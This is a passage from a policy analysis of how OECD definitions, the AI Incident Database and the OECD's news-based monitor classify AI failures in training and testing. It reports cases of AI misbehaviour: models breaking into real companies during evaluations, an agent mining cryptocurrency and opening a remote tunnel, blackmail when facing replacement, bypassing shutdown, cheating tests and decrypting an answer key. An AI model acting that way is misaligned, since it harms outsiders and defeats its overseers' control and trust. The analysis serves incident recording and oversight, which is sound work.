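The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which sorts news stories automatically, offers some evidence that failures before deployment can be classed as incidents in practice. Its entry on the Claude break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), has the label "AI Incident" under harms (c) and (d). Another entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), has the same label under harm (b), which covers critical infrastructure. Language models wrote the explanations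 in both entries, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official view. The entries also put similar break-ins under different kinds of harm, and it is doubtful that a company that hosts AI models is critical infrastructure. Harm to property would have been the simpler choice for both.

### Whether a developer's wasted computing power is harm

The mining agent is a borderline case of harm to property. The only reported loss from its cryptocurrency mining was computing time that its developers had paid for.

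Read literally, the definition covers this event. The developers belong to an organisation, organisations can suffer harm, and the OECD counts financial loss as harm to property. The agent's behaviour during development led to the loss. The definition sets no minimum, so if the agent had mined for an hour on eight processors that cost $3 an hour each, the event would still qualify with a loss of $24.

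Aviation and nuclear safety both have precedents for counting an operator's own losses. Under United States aviation rules, substantial damage to the aircraft can make an event an accident, even though the aircraft normally belongs to the airline or another owner who agreed to its use. The international scale for nuclear events counts significant consequences for the facility as well as for people and the environment. But the words "substantial" and "significant" exclude small losses, and the OECD's basic definition has no such qualifier.

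Without a limit, the literal reading covers too much. The flipped-sign run used up a night of computing and produced a useless model because of a programming error, which was also a financial loss that followed from development. The same is true of every failed training run, and a laboratory may have many in a week. If each one is an incident, the word no longer distinguishes harm from the ordinary cost of research.

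A sensible limit would compare the loss with what the developer had agreed to spend. A laboratory that starts a training run accepts that it may fail and budgets for that risk. The flipped-sign researchers had accepted the cost of a failed experiment, but ROME's developers never agreed to pay for cryptocurrency mining. By this test, the mining agent caused an incident and the flipped sign did not, unless it harmed a rater. The OECD definitions do not include this limit, so a regulator or database editor would have to add it.

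AIM does not settle whether lost processor time is harm. The OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), AIM's entry on the case, lists "Economic/Property" as the type of harm, but nobody seems to have considered the question. The explanation under the label is about other events, including a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot and failures at Amazon's cloud service, apparently because the model that wrote it worked from an article that covered several stories.

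Even if the mining case qualifies as an incident because of the financial loss, that is a poor reason to record it. The alarming part is that an agent in training opened a remote-access channel to an outside address without being asked, and this cost the developers almost nothing. A record based on financial loss would describe the electricity and processor time used for mining, and an identical agent that opened the channel but never mined would not be recorded.

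Under (d), the OECD counts harm to an organisation's reputation, even if the harm is indirect. The blackmail test harmed nobody, but it made headlines around the world that may have hurt Anthropic's reputation. Read literally, the definition could turn a contained test failure into an incident when the press covers it unfavourably, and a developer could prevent the incident by keeping quiet. The OECD surely did not intend this. The simplest fix is to count only harm caused by what the system did, not harm caused by people learning about it.

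### Hazards and near misses

The OECD defines an AI hazard in almost the same way as an AI incident, with the same list of harms and the same references to development, use and malfunction. The difference is that an incident has already led to harm, while a hazard "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident.

Two of the OECD's clarifications matter most for training and testing. The first is that hazards "may be present at any stage of the AI system lifecycle", and the second is that near misses, which the OECD describes as "events that could have led to an AI incident", are hazards. A hazard can also lie outside the model, in its design, its training or the conditions in which it operates.

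A faulty test environment can be a hazard before any model misbehaves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins made possible by an unintended internet connection. The connection was a hazard from the moment it existed, because it could plausibly lead to an incident. The incident began later, when a model used the connection to reach a real company. Anyone who noticed the connection before then could have recorded it as a hazard.

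An earlier scheme, included in the 2023 stocktaking, separated near misses from hazards. In it, the OECD's experts ranked events in four tiers, from hazard through near miss and incident to severe incident. For example, a self-driving car on sale with a known defect is a hazard. If the car fails to stop at a junction, that is a near miss if nobody is hurt and an incident if someone is.

In that scheme, a near miss was an event in which an AI system almost caused harm and luck, rather than a safety measure, prevented it. This condition would have excluded most contained test failures, because a sandbox is a safety measure. For example, if a firewall blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, the attempt would not have counted as a near miss.

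The experts later dropped the separate tier for near misses and merged them into hazards. According to the OECD, they could not find an objective way to tell when a hazard had come close to causing an incident. The 2024 definition contains no condition about luck. This helps anyone who wants to record contained failures, since an attempt that a firewall stopped can now count as a hazard. It also makes the category less informative, because a car that runs a red light and nearly hits a pedestrian now has the same label as a defective car in a showroom.

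Some workshop participants had also expected mandatory reporting to discourage companies from reporting failures voluntarily, so that near misses might go unrecorded. They thought voluntary reporting could work only with strong trust between those involved, because a company that reports a failure risks its reputation.

### Two readings of "could plausibly lead to"

When the hazard definition is applied to a failed test, "could plausibly lead to" can mean either that the event itself nearly caused harm (the *close-call reading*) or that the event reveals a tendency that might cause harm later, perhaps elsewhere and after release (the *tendency reading*).

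The OECD's wording supports both readings. The clarification about near misses describes a past event that "could have led" to an incident, which fits a close call. The definition itself concerns incidents that could still happen, and it includes circumstances as well as events. The OECD also counts AI-related risks as hazards, to the extent that they could lead to incidents. One example of a hazard in the stocktaking is poor-quality training data, which might produce a biased system that later harms people. Poor-quality data is not a close call, so the tendency reading fits the text better, with close calls as one kind of hazard.

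Whether the blackmail test was a hazard depends on this choice. On the close-call reading it was not. For someone to have suffered, the engineer, the affair, the company and its emails would all have had to be real, and that would have been a different event rather than a small change to this one.

On the tendency reading, the blackmail in the test was probably a hazard. A model that blackmails someone in a fictional office might do the same in a real one, and Anthropic was about to release this model to customers with real offices and emails. Such failures are *precursors*, meaning that they threatened nobody when they happened but show a tendency that could cause harm after release. It is much less clear how serious the hazard was, because the testers had left the model few alternatives.

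Strictly, the test itself is not a hazard, because it ended when the testers closed the session and so could not lead to an incident. The model's tendency to resort to blackmail when it faces replacement could lead to one, so the hazard is best understood as that circumstance, and the test as evidence of it.

If the hazard is the model's tendency to reward hack, one record can cover every reward hack in a training run and include how often they occurred. The record can also be closed when the developer fixes or abandons the model.

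The source of the tendency also matters. The coding-cheat model was an experiment and had little chance of harming a customer, but the loopholes in its real training exercises could teach another model the same habits. The hazard therefore lay more in the exercises than in the model. The OECD's clarification covers this because it includes elements of training as well as the model.

The police tip went further because it reached an outsider. The model that sent it was already on the market, but that makes no difference under the OECD's definition. Since the tip ended up as spam, harm of any of the four kinds is hard to identify.

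On the close-call reading, this is a clear hazard because only the spam label would have had to be different. A detective might then have spent days looking for a person who was never there, or come to suspect someone who had been at the scene. It is also a hazard on the tendency reading, because the model submitted invented information through a form where false information could do harm.

The label is the same under both readings, but the hazard is different. The close call was a single message, and the danger passed when the police set it aside. The tendency lasted longer, since another Anthropic model reportedly submitted 19 visa applications in August, after the tip was already in the spam folder. Better spam filtering by the Philadelphia police might be a response to the close call. Anthropic instead cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which makes more sense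 as a response to the tendency.

Contained test failures often count as hazards on the tendency reading but rarely on the close-call reading. A well-built sandbox makes a close call unlikely, because several barriers would have to fail before anyone outside was harmed. A developer that contains its tests better therefore has fewer hazards on the close-call reading, even if its models are becoming more dangerous.

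### Serious incidents, disasters and serious hazards

The OECD also defines three categories for more severe cases. A serious incident is a kind of incident, a disaster is a kind of serious incident, and a serious hazard is a kind of hazard.

| Term | What it takes | How the cases fit |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | Actual harm of at least one of the four kinds | The name mix-up, in which a model deleted a real company's records |
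| Serious AI incident | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious breach of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment | The Uber crash |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources | None |
| AI hazard | Something that could plausibly lead to an incident | The police tip |
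| Serious AI hazard | Something that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster | Arguably the Hugging Face breach |

The Uber crash is the only one of the thirteen cases that clearly reaches the serious level, because a person died. The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify. Agents took control of real servers, but a disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to qualify, and engineers can rebuild servers. The breach might still qualify as serious harm to property. The OECD does not define "serious" and accepts that each jurisdiction may judge it differently.

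An event can be both an incident and a hazard. The Hugging Face breach was an incident because it did actual harm. It also showed that OpenAI's agents would attack outside companies to score well on a test. If their next target had been a hospital, patients might have died, so the breach is also a plausible serious hazard, even if the harm it did was modest. The short version of the definitions, in which an event is either harmful or potentially harmful, leaves out this overlap.

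Under the OECD's wording, a group of small hazards can also add up to a serious one. This is useful for training runs, where a steady rise in cheating might matter even if a single attempt hardly does. OpenAI found such a rise when it reviewed one of its own runs. An editor could treat that rise as one serious hazard without deciding that any single attempt was serious.

The OECD loosened its definition of a serious hazard while developing it. The 2023 stocktaking proposed that a serious hazard be one with a "high probability" of leading to a serious incident, much as European aviation law defines a serious incident as one where an accident was highly probable. By 2024 the OECD had dropped this condition. A serious hazard now has to meet the same plausibility test as an ordinary one and differs only in the severity of the potential harm. A very unlikely catastrophe can therefore qualify if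 it is judged plausible.

### A word without a threshold

The OECD attaches no probability to "plausibly" and gives no procedure for deciding what is plausible. On the tendency reading, almost any failed safety test counts as a hazard. Developers test for a behaviour because they think it could cause harm after release, so it would be strange to call that harm implausible once a test has shown evidence of the behaviour.

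The definitions set no minimum for either the likelihood or the amount of harm. A hazard must plausibly lead to an incident, but that incident may involve only a modest financial loss. An agent that wastes a little of its customer's money in a test is therefore a hazard, as is an agent that helps to build a biological weapon.

According to Anthropic, the first scan in its search for further break-ins flagged 9.2 million transcripts with possible signs of internet access. Most of these were presumably harmless, and some of the access was probably intended, but unplanned internet access was the circumstance that led to the four break-ins. Anyone trying to record every hazard would have had to decide which of the millions of transcripts showed a plausible enough risk of an incident.

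One remedy could be for a government to require reports only above a certain level of risk, which the OECD describes as a function of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. The OECD had already considered a similar idea for severity. It found that terms without numbers risk being vague and subjective, while numbers can be arbitrary, and a threshold in US dollars may need adjusting from one country to another.

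For AI, the numbers may not exist anyway. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 blog post in which three authors give their own views, makes this point about many emerging risks, because there is little historical evidence, models change quickly, and behaviour in controlled tests does not always predict behaviour after release. The last reason weakens the tendency reading, because a failure in a test may never recur outside it. But it also makes the harm hard to rule out, as an editor would have to do to reject a hazard as implausible.

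The OECD answers such complaints by saying that it never meant to decide how much governments should cover. It wanted definitions that were not "overly prescriptive", and it left each jurisdiction to choose which incidents and hazards to address. One country might require companies to report only serious incidents, while another might add serious hazards, or hazards found in tests of the most capable models. Calling something a hazard creates no duty to report it, so a broad definition does not by itself burden companies.

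This is a fair defence of the definition as a shared vocabulary, but a weaker defence of it as a tool for collecting records. In 2023 the OECD listed "clear criteria" and the ability to compare reports across borders among the goals of a successful framework. If France counts every failed safety test as a hazard and Japan counts only close calls, their totals can't be compared.

Thresholds are missing for actual harm as well. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination and not just a national response, and proposes a common framework. At the low end of the scale, contained test failures need a similar rule to separate a tendency worth recording from the many small failures that testing exists to find.

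## How the AI Incident Database separates incidents, near harm and issues

The OECD can leave it to governments to decide how much possible harm is worth recording, but the editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) have to decide each time somebody submits a story about an AI failure. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains how they should decide. The current text is Version 2, dated October 1, 2026.

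The guide defines an *AI incident* as an alleged event that harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment, and in which an AI system played an important part. An *AI issue* is an alleged harm or near harm that has not happened yet or that nobody has detected. Both definitions include "alleged" because the database records claims from public sources without determining whether they are true.

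The database also separates reports from incidents. A report is a document written by someone other than the database's editors, such as a news story, a court filing or a company's blog post. An incident record is the editors' own short, numbered account of one event, and many reports can support it.

### The five-question test

Editors ask five questions before they create an incident record:

1. Is there a specific event, or a series of events that an editor can trace? A general risk or trend is not enough.
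2. Is there an identifiable AI system? The exact model may be unknown.
3. Did the AI system help to cause the harmful event?
4. Was there harm or credible near harm to some person, property, institution or social system, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

For the third question, editors use a but-for test, asking whether this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If a company's AI programme leaks staff data because of ordinary faulty access controls, the answer is yes, and the leak is outside the database's scope. The AI system does not have to be the main cause. In Anthropic's four cyber tests, people left an internet connection open by mistake, but the break-ins would not have happened without a model to use it, so those cases pass the test.

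Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody can be certain what would have happened without the AI system. The guide avoids some of this difficulty by requiring only a judgment about what would probably have happened.

The fourth question rules out most training failures. When Anthropic's experimental model learned to cheat on coding exercises and then tried to sabotage safety code, there was a specific event, an identifiable AI system and a detailed paper about both, but no one was harmed or nearly harmed.

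The harm does not need to be severe. A faulty court filing can qualify even if somebody later corrected it, and so can an unjustified account suspension. A chatbot company that wrongly locks a customer out for a week may therefore have caused an incident, while a model that repeatedly threatens blackmail in a safety test has not, because the engineer it threatens is fictional.

### Failures that stay inside testing

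The guide lists seven kinds of material that editors should normally leave out of the incident collection. Two of them cover much of what happens in training and testing. One is benchmark failures, model errors and hallucinations that "remain inside testing or private drafting" and have no consequential use. The other is proof-of-concept security demonstrations, unless they lead to harm from exploitation or to credible near harm outside the demonstration.

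The guide's treatment of legal errors helps explain the first exclusion. If a chatbot invents a court case and a lawyer deletes it from a draft, that is normally a product error or an issue. It becomes an incident if the lawyer files the draft with a court with the invented case still in it, even though the model's mistake is the same.

Both exclusions are defaults that an editor may override when a source documents a concrete event that meets the causal and harm tests. Such an event would have passed the five questions anyway, so the override mainly keeps editors from rejecting a case like the name mix-up, in which Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company, merely because it happened during a test.

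Editors may also depart from any rule in the guide if following it to the letter would make a record inaccurate, hard to read or unfair to its sources. They should keep such departures narrow and note the reason for the important ones. These grounds all concern the quality of a record, not the importance of the failure, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to force an issue into an incident record just because its topic matters. Editors therefore cannot easily record a contained test failure as an incident, however alarming it is.

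### What counts as near harm

An event counts as near harm only if the AI system helped to create a chain of events that could "readily" have produced harm, and a factor independent of the system prevented that harm. A built-in safeguard that worked as intended does not count as an independent factor.

The guide illustrates this with two robots. If a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, it usually is not. The guide doesn't give a reason for the distinction, but a sensible one is that the second robot was safe as a whole even though part of it went wrong, while the first was safe only because someone happened to be near the switch.

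The database's definition has included near harm for years, and such events get ordinary incident numbers. Paeth and colleagues cite Incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes a more recent example, Incident 1374, in which a sepsis alert reportedly generated by AI prompted potentially inappropriate fluid treatment for a dialysis patient, and a clinician stepped in.

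Under this rule, an agent's failed attempt to reach the internet from a sandbox is clearly not near harm. The testers built the sandbox to stop such attempts, so it resembles the robot that shuts itself down. The blackmail test and the coding cheat are even weaker candidates, because neither involved a chain of events leading to a real victim.

The classification is just as clear for a misconfigured test that reached real systems. In all four of Anthropic's cyber tests, models broke into outsiders' systems, so there was actual harm and no need to consider near harm. In the stand-down case, the model stopped only after it had broken into a real company's application. If it had stopped before the break-in, the case would have been like that of the self-stopping robot, and there would probably have been no incident to record.

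The guide's more specific rule for failed attacks is that an attempted exploit can be near harm if a real target was involved in a documented chain of events that could credibly have led to harm, and if an external intervention, a failed step or some independent circumstance prevented it. Atherton and McGregor add that editors should not classify every blocked probe as near harm.

Including "a failed step" makes this rule looser than the general one, because a step can fail through the attacking agent's own mistake, which is hardly an external factor. The Epoch probe, in which agents tried exploits on a research group's website and obtained no private data, could therefore qualify whether the agents failed because of the website's defences or their own mistakes. The harm would still have to be credible, which depends on how close the agents came to succeeding.

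The false police tip probably counts as near harm too, because the spam label that kept it from investigators had nothing to do with Anthropic or its model.

### When developer, tester and safeguard are one organisation

The mining agent, ROME, is much harder to classify. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment and mined* reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall caught it. A cloud provider's firewall would look external if a small start-up had trained the agent on rented servers, but ROME's researchers were affiliated with Alibaba, so the developer and the firewall's owner belonged to the same corporate family. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) also calls the alarms "internal".

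Common ownership cannot settle whether a factor is external, though, because the rule requires independence from the system itself. The guide counts the worker who cuts the robot's power as an external factor, even though that worker may well have the same employer as the people who installed the robot.

The guide defines an AI system broadly, so that it can include tools, databases, human operators and an organisation's workflows as well as the model. On that definition, the training servers, the firewall and the engineers who read its alerts could all be parts of the system, in which case nothing at Alibaba was external to it. If the system is only ROME and the tools it used, the firewall was external. It protected a network and would presumably have flagged a human intruder in the same way.

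The sepsis case suggests that editors tend to use the narrower reading in practice. A clinician who responds to a hospital's alerts is arguably part of the hospital's workflow for using them, yet editors gave the event an incident number. If the clinician counts as external, an Alibaba engineer who investigates an alarm might too. The comparison is limited, because the hospital's chain of events ended with a patient.

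A better test might be whether the developer was relying on the safeguard to contain the AI system. A sandbox clearly meets this test, so it counts as built in. The firewall probably doesn't, because ROME's developers first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network, which suggests they weren't relying on it to catch their own agent. The guide doesn't include this test, but it fits both robot cases. It would also help classify safety reviews, since a routine check of every test run would count as built in, while a one-off search prompted by another company's scandal would be closer to the worker who happened to be near the switch.

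The 20 visa applications that a model reportedly filed with the US State Department would still be difficult to classify. The department had not yet processed them when reviewers found them, and either the delay or the review may have prevented harm. The delay was external to Anthropic, which had built the model and run the test. If the reviewers worked for Anthropic, an editor would have to decide whether the delay or the review had prevented the harm.

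Even if Alibaba's firewall was external, it is doubtful that the mining case counts as near harm. The firewall raised an alarm, but the violations recurred over several runs, so it is unclear what the alarm prevented. The better argument for an incident record is that some harm did occur. The guide counts financial loss as harm and allows an organisation to be the victim, and ROME used processors that its developers wanted for something else. An editor would still have to decide whether this loss was more than ordinary friction.

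### Why the database has issues

For the database's first two years, editors could only accept a submission as an incident or leave it out. They accumulated a backlog of reports that did not qualify as incidents but still seemed useful. By late 2022 the database had more than 300 incidents and more than 2,000 reports. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a more permissive category for the backlog, called "issues".

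One example was a set of at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. Editors were holding them until the system was known to have misidentified someone. They could instead have argued that the system's existence already harmed Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination, but this raised the question of whether human guards would have done the same harm without it. Classifying the reports as issues let editors include them in the database without deciding whether the system had already caused harm. If a misidentification later became known, editors could attach the reports to a new incident.

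In a blog post about the change, McGregor and colleagues give three examples of stories that are not incidents. The first is about an AI "prosecutor" in China, where the harm had not happened yet. The second is a general warning about deepfakes in online relationships, with no specific case. The third, which is closest to a failure in testing, is about researchers who showed that small changes to a street sign could fool a machine-learning system. It doesn't count as an incident because nobody had exploited the weakness.

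The two-tier design came from computer security and aviation. Security specialists distinguish a vulnerability, such as a flaw in web server software, from an exposure, such as a server that leaks private data because of that flaw. McGregor and colleagues argued that people should not need to see an exposure before they fix a vulnerability. They also expected a second tier to encourage disclosure if countries began to penalise companies for hiding incidents. A company could report an unclear case first, perhaps in return for a waiver of penalties, and leave its classification for later.

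The guide now describes an issue as a hazard, vulnerability, recurring concern or potential harm that is not yet tied to a qualifying event. Examples include a paper showing that a type of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack and a study that reports a pattern without identifying particular cases. A published account of the blackmail test or the coding cheat would easily fit this definition.

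Paeth and colleagues call issues "incidents waiting to happen" and planned in 2024 to align them with the OECD's hazards. Version 2 of the guide still uses "issue". Renaming the category would not be enough to align the two schemes, because the OECD counts near misses as hazards while AIID counts near harm as an incident. For example, a self-driving car running a red light and just missing a pedestrian is an incident under AIID's definitions but a hazard under the OECD's.

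### What a report loses as an issue

The database keeps each issue's title, author, date, web address and full text available, and users can search issues and incidents together. But an issue is stored only as a report, and most of the features that make the database useful for research are part of incident records.

An issue has no incident number, so people cannot cite it as an event. It has a publication date but no event date, and no summary by the editors. It also lacks the incident record's fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the AI systems involved. Editors have no place to attach responses to it, such as an investigation or a change in a company's testing rules.

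An incident number also groups reports of the same event. The name mix-up has 16 reports under one number, so a reader who finds one can find the rest. If 16 news stories about the blackmail test were filed as issues, nothing would mark them as accounts of the same test.

Most counts also leave out issues. The database's page for each company shows how many incidents the company was involved in, excluding issues. Outside researchers also build on the incident records. The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies every AIID incident by cause, type of risk, risk level under the EU AI Act and severity across 13 categories of harm. An engineer who wanted to compare cases of reward hacking in training would have to find the reports by keyword and classify them by hand.

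### Which cases have incident numbers

At least five of the thirteen cases have their own incident records, and in all five a model got into outsiders' systems.

| Case | Incident number | Wording in the title |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 1604 | "Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation" |
| Name mix-up | 1627 | "Reportedly Compromised Real Company's Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation" |
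| Booby-trapped package | 1628 | "Reportedly Published Malicious PyPI Package That Compromised Real Security Company During Evaluation" |
| Stand-down | 1629 | "Reportedly Scanned 9,000 Targets and Compromised Real Company's Application During Evaluation" |
| Failed abort | A separate record, linked to 1627 | "Reportedly Gained Unauthorized Admin Access to Third-Party System During Cybersecurity Evaluation" |

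All five titles mention the evaluation, and three include the word "real", which separates these cases from an ordinary failed test. All five also use "reportedly", although OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own models' break-ins. Version 2 of the guide advises editors to state an event directly once a company has admitted it, so the titles may change.

Anthropic announced three of the break-ins together, but editors gave each its own number. The database attaches a single news story, Wired's *Anthropic Says Claude Hacked Into 3 Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), to all three. The four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company share one record.

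That record, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026), lists both Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments, as deployers of the model. The guide defines a deployer as whoever selected, operated or authorised the system in a real-world setting. The database has no separate field for testers, so an incident during testing looks much like one involving a released product unless the reader notices the word "evaluation". The incident is dated July 30, 2026, the day of Anthropic's announcement, because Anthropic had not said exactly when the break-in happened.

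Editors have also included events from tests and internal use when the effects spread. The AI Incident Database's page *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* lists Incident 1633, in which agents reportedly took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet while the institute, a British government body, was testing them. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and all 19 are in one record.

Two entries in a later roundup by Atherton are less clear-cut. In Incident 1613, Claude Mythos Preview reportedly posted details of a sandbox exploit on public websites during an Anthropic evaluation. The title does not name a victim, so editors may have counted the publication itself as harm or near harm. In Incident 1471, an internal AI agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees. As far as the title shows, the data never left the company, so harm inside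 the developer's own organisation can evidently be enough for an entry to qualify as an incident.

Experimental systems can also receive incident numbers. Incident 37, on the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* page, concerns a hiring tool that Amazon reportedly developed between 2014 and 2017. According to its title, the tool was experimental and allegedly displayed gender bias when it ranked candidates.

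The mining agent appears to have no AIID incident record, though the OECD's automated monitor has an entry for it. News of the case spread in March 2026, but it is not among the 257 incidents AIID added from February to July of that year. Editors may never have received a report of it, so its absence does not prove that they rejected it. The Meta record makes it harder to argue that the case falls outside AIID's rules merely because only the developer was harmed.

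### Whether the rule is too narrow

Atherton and McGregor don't want to require severe injury, because the database would then miss most of the harm that AI systems do. They also don't want to accept every software defect, because readers could then no longer infer from an incident number that anyone had been affected. The present rule keeps the database focused on events that had consequences or nearly did.

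The rule also avoids penalising developers for safety testing. Safety tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour, so a test that does this inside a sealed environment has worked. If each such result counted as an incident, the companies that tested most would have the worst records. The guide warns researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates, but journalists and politicians are likely to do so anyway.

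Adding an incident also takes labour, because human editors write the record and people later classify it. AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, while a single training run could contain thousands of reward hacks.

McGregor and colleagues had already proposed a way to deal with repetition, which weakens this last argument. An incident *variant* is an event that involves the same AI system as a known incident, with similar causes and harms, and it is filed under that incident's number. One record could cover all the cheating in a training run this way, but at present it can't because a variant must itself be an incident.

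The main objection to the narrow rule is that it makes the record depend on the test environment as much as on the model. For example, two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 might be unable to reach their fictional target and try to attack a company with the same name, but only one has a working internet connection. That copy would cause an incident with 16 reports. The other would get an error message, and its attempt would be at most an issue, if anyone published it. An engineer studying the model's behavior could learn nearly as much from the failed attempt.

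The near-harm rule has a similar weakness. The robot that shuts itself down and the one a worker had to stop both moved abnormally, and other manufacturers would want to know why. It is reasonable to treat the first robot as less dangerous because its safeguard worked, but manufacturers could learn just as much from its fault.

The narrow rule therefore leaves out too much for learning from failures, mostly because AIID does so little with issues. The CVE list gives each software flaw a number, whether or not anyone has exploited it, but AIID numbers events and does not number issues. The identifier that McGregor and colleagues designed in 2022 to let several databases share records also has fields only for the database, the incident and the variant.

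Editors could keep the current definition of an incident and give selected issues a number, a summary and the same developer and system fields that incidents have. They would not need to include every failed benchmark, and could begin with failures that a developer has described in detail, such as the coding cheat, where most of the information for a record is already public.

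## How reporting forms and news coverage decide what is recorded

A failure that fits a definition can be recorded only if somebody notices it and makes it public, and if a form or database has a place for it. The OECD's definition of a hazard is broad enough to cover most contained test failures, so whether the OECD has a record of one depends mainly on its reporting form and on AIM, its monitor built from news stories.

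### The OECD's reporting form

Perset and colleagues set out the form in March 2025. Governments can use it for voluntary or mandatory reporting and can add to it. Seven of its 29 fields are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the event, details of the person submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

The form's designers began with 88 possible fields from four existing schemes. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three schemes and added 19 others that seemed useful. Two of the schemes, AIID and AIM, depend largely on published reports. The third lists recalls of products already on sale, and the fourth classifies AI systems by how people use them. None of the four was designed for unreleased systems, which probably explains some of the gaps in the form.

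The form does accept events without harm. Its options for severity include "hazard" and "serious hazard", and its options for the submitter include somebody who works for the system's developer. An Anthropic employee could therefore use it to report the coding cheat, in which an experimental model learned to fool automatic tests and then tried to sabotage safety code. These are the fields that matter most:

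| Field | Answer for the coding cheat | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the AI system (mandatory) | Direct cause, and perhaps developer error | None, since submitters can choose several links |
| Supporting material (mandatory) | The published paper | A failure with no paper would need internal logs |
| Severity (mandatory) | Hazard | None, if a tendency counts as a hazard |
| Type of harm (mandatory) | "Other", with a note that there was none | No option for an event without harm |
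| Affected stakeholders | Nobody | No option for nobody |
| Breadth of deployment | None | The smallest option is a pilot project |
| Business function | Research and development | The same answer fits a drug company that uses AI in its laboratory |
| Steps to reproduce the event | The training method in the paper | None |

The mandatory question about harm is the most awkward, because the coding cheat caused none of the seven listed types, which range from physical injury to violations of rights. The employee could choose the harms that such a model might cause one day. But a model that sabotages safety tools could contribute to almost any harm on the list, so the answer would carry little information. It would also look the same as a report of real harm unless the reader checked the severity field.

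The form has no field for the stage at which the event happened. The closest field is breadth of deployment, but it is optional, and even a pilot project already has users. A submitter can mention training in the description, but a researcher looking for every training failure would then have to read all the descriptions.

Searching by business function would not work either. AIM uses the same list of functions, and the OECD's entry on the mining agent is labelled "Research and development". The OECD's pages on the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's break-ins have the label "ICT management and information security" instead, although those failures also happened in tests, so a search for research and development would miss both.

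Adding a field for the stage would not be hard. CSET's second set of codes for AIID incidents already covers testing, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. Annotators record whether the event was a test by the developer or by users, and whether it took place in controlled conditions or operational ones, which resemble real use. The Uber crash was a developer's test in operational conditions. The name mix-up would be harder to code, because Anthropic believed the conditions were controlled until it discovered the internet connection.

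The OECD is still developing the process for public submissions to AIM, so for now an event enters AIM only through the news.

### From news story to AIM entry

AIM runs every day and looks at events from the previous one to four days. It works in five steps:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM takes the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
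2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models sort each article in the same way, this time using its text. The event takes the most common label among its articles. If no article describes an incident or hazard, AIM drops the event.
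4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and details such as the type of harm. It works from three articles, chosen by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries.
5. AIM finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them covers the same event. If none does, AIM creates a new entry.

The OECD gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards this process finds, around 10 a day and an average of 30 a day, and does not explain the difference. One of them may be out of date.

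A training failure that stays inside the company cannot enter a database built from news coverage. One that becomes public is recorded only if journalists cover it, and its label depends on how they describe it. If two of three articles about a contained test describe possible future harm and the third describes an attack, the majority rule makes the event a hazard. If two describe an attack, the same test is labeled an incident.

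The OECD's AIM entry *OpenAI Investigates Reward Hacking and Obfuscated Cheating in Advanced AI Systems* (2025) illustrates such differences. It covers OpenAI research which found that models could exploit loopholes during training and hide their intentions when developers penalised them for deception. Of ten articles in the entry, nine are labelled "AI Hazard". The tenth, from India Today, is labelled "Complementary Information" because the classifying model treated it as background rather than an event. That label is not among the three in the OECD's description of its method.

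The models also apply it inconsistently. The OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) concerns tests for covert misbehaviour. The explanation for one article describes plausible future harm, which should make the event a hazard, but concludes that the article is only complementary information. If every article about a training failure had been classified this way, AIM would presumably have dropped the failure.

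### Labels for failures in testing

AIM's labels mostly depend on whether the failure reached outsiders. The OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025) classifies the blackmail test as a hazard and also covers tests in which OpenAI's o3 model bypassed shutdown commands. A separate entry on o3, the OECD's *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2025), has the same label. So does the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), about a model that identified which published test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

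| Event | AIM's label | Types of harm listed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reward hacking research | Hazard | Public interest, rights |
| Blackmail test | Hazard | Psychological, reputational, rights, public interest |
| o3 shutdown tests | Hazard | Economic or property, reputational, public interest, rights |
| Decrypted answer key | Hazard | Reputational |
| Mining agent | No severity label, but the explanation argues for an incident | Economic or property |
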